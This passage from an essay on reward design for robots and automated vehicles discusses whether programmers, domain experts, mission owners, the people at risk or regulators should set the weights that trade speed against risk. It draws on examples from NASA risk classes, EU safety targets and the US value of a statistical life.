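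Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark scores for simple manipulation tasks (0.78) but poorly for tasks with patients (0.36). Video doesn't show contact force, which a real patient would have felt. This is a practical reason to ask the people a machine touches as well as those who watch it.

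### Programmers and domain experts

Programmers usually set the numbers now, and the best argument for leaving this to them is that they can find out what effect a number has. A hospital manager who asks for "a high penalty for collisions" cannot tell whether 200 is high. Booth and colleagues' study weakens this argument, since more than half of the participants could not choose four numbers that captured a simple goal. Skill with rewards also doesn't give anyone the right to decide how much danger a pedestrian should face. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) describes the designer's role as ambiguous, since designers may think they are passing on how people already do a task when they have the power to reorganise it.

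Domain experts know more than programmers about the harm. A cardiologist knows what two minutes of delay do to a patient, and a soil specialist knows where a rover will sink. Rigley and colleagues replaced many of a programmer's guesses with models from such fields. However, no one can work out from the survival curve for cardiac arrest how many bystanders a drone may endanger to save those two minutes.

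Experts can also be wrong about the facts. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that, for everyone else, this possibility may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose experts put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that they have missed something and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and the experts' own estimate accounts for only about 1 of those 11, so a public that worries more than the experts is not necessarily irrational.

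### Mission owners

The owner of a machine has the strongest claim to set the numbers when only the machine is at stake. If a rover gets stuck on Mars, the agency that paid for it loses the rover and the scientists who rely on it lose their results, but no bystander is harmed. In Hansson's terms, the same people decide, are exposed to the risk and benefit from it.

NASA formally assigns robotic missions to four risk classes, from A, with the least tolerance for risk, to D, with the most, based on factors such as priority, cost and complexity. The class guides how much testing and backup hardware the engineers must provide. This puts the decision about risk on record before anyone writes a reward, so a programmer can't quietly let an expensive rover take more risk. But the class doesn't specify a numerical penalty. Engineers on a class A mission still have to work out whether reaching a particular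 rock justifies the risk of crossing a particular slope, and two teams could translate the same class into very different values of L.

The owner's authority is much weaker on a public street. A delivery company gains from every minute its robots save, while pedestrians bear most of the physical risk. The company pays for some of the harm through lawsuits and lost trade, but it pays nothing for a near miss that frightens an old man off the pavement.

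### The people at risk

People who face a danger have the most obvious claim to a say in it. They may also know things the designer does not, such as which crossing schoolchildren use. Several research groups are building tools that would let people without programming skills shape a reward. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) derives the reward terms from people's stated objectives, then narrows the weights by asking people which of two outcomes they prefer.

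Two questions show how this could work for the two-route robot. If someone prefers the 12-step route to the 6-step one, L must be above 133. If they also prefer it to the 500-step detour, L must be below 488,000. Any value in between fits both answers, and further questions can narrow the range. But if a neighbour wants the robot to take the detour, no value of L satisfies both people, however many more questions they are asked.

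*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) tests an even quicker method. A stakeholder describes the objectives in words, and a language model judges pairs of imagined runs on the stakeholder's behalf. This avoids dangerous trials, but the language model makes every decision that the description leaves open. The paper does not settle what people can or should specify. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well a reward matches a stakeholder's stated preferences, and warns that the result may mislead if those preferences differ from what the person really believes.

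Surveys reach more people, but the answers depend on the question. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a virtual driving study to support their claim that most road users favour the lowest total risk. They also cite research showing that passengers have a personal incentive to choose cars that protect them whatever the risk to others. The same person may therefore favour the lowest total risk as a general rule but buy a car that puts its passengers first. Geisslinger and colleagues expect that self-driving cars will have to be much safer than human drivers before most people accept them.

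A survey could turn that demand into a target for a whole fleet, such as being five times as safe as human drivers. The target would be less useful for choosing between paths A and B, because a fleet can meet it on average and still put most of the remaining risk on pedestrians. Waiting for cars that meet the target can also lead to more deaths. If cars that are twice as safe as human drivers are ready years earlier, keeping the earlier cars off the road leaves everyone at greater risk, including the people who answered the survey.

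### Regulators and official figures

A regulator can protect people who were not consulted, and can bind every manufacturer at once. A common rule matters because a company that protects pedestrians more than its rivals do may lose passengers. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that regulators already set acceptable risk, since every speed limit trades some safety for shorter journeys.

Official standards mostly leave the numbers open. A framework document from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe requires that an automated vehicle not cause any "non-tolerable risk", but doesn't specify what people should tolerate. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Under German law, if an accident is unavoidable and several lives are at stake, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics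 such as age. Abouelazm and colleagues found that the main engineering standards for vehicle safety don't define safety in a form that a designer could put into a reward.

A European Union regulation from 2022 sets an indicative target for automated vehicles of one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average of 30 kilometres an hour, this is one death per 300 million kilometres. A designer could turn the target into a limit on risk, but it covers all deaths together, so a fleet could meet it even if every person killed were a pedestrian.

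Governments also put a price on risk. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure for weighing small reductions in the risk of death against their cost. At that value, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of a death is worth $11.60. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, the car should accept a delay of up to about 35 minutes to avoid that risk. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing the whole reward in money, as the expected gain or loss to everyone the trip affects. This would remove much of the guesswork in choosing weights and give outsiders a figure they could check.

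The suggestion has a moral problem that is hard to see when everything is measured in dollars. Adding up gains and losses across everyone applies the average principle to dollars, so the total is the same whether the risk falls on the passenger who saves the time or on a pedestrian. A regulator who wants to protect the pedestrian would need to set a separate limit on the pedestrian's risk, or assign a higher dollar value to risks that people have not chosen.

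### When people disagree about what is right

Even a perfectly fair procedure has to handle disagreement. The Moral Machine experiment, which asked people around the world about crash dilemmas, found that preferences vary widely between cultures. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore leave the weights in their planner open and want all road users to agree on them. They also say that individuals may want different settings and that users should have a choice. These two wishes conflict, because a passenger who chooses the weights also chooses how much risk pedestrians bear.

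Some of the disagreement is harmless, because different weights often lead to the same decision. Everyone who gives the average less than eight times the weight of equality sends the car along path B. Someone who cares only about the number of injuries will still want path A, and a survey can't show that they are wrong.

A majority vote would settle the matter, but if most voters ride in cars, they can choose routes that put the risk on pedestrians. A veto for everyone at risk would prevent that, but it would also stop the car from driving at all. A cap on the risk that any one person may bear without consent is less extreme than either. With a cap of 3%, the car may not take path A even if most people prefer it, but it may still take path B. Passengers could then no longer outvote pedestrians about path A, but the two groups would still have to agree on the cap.
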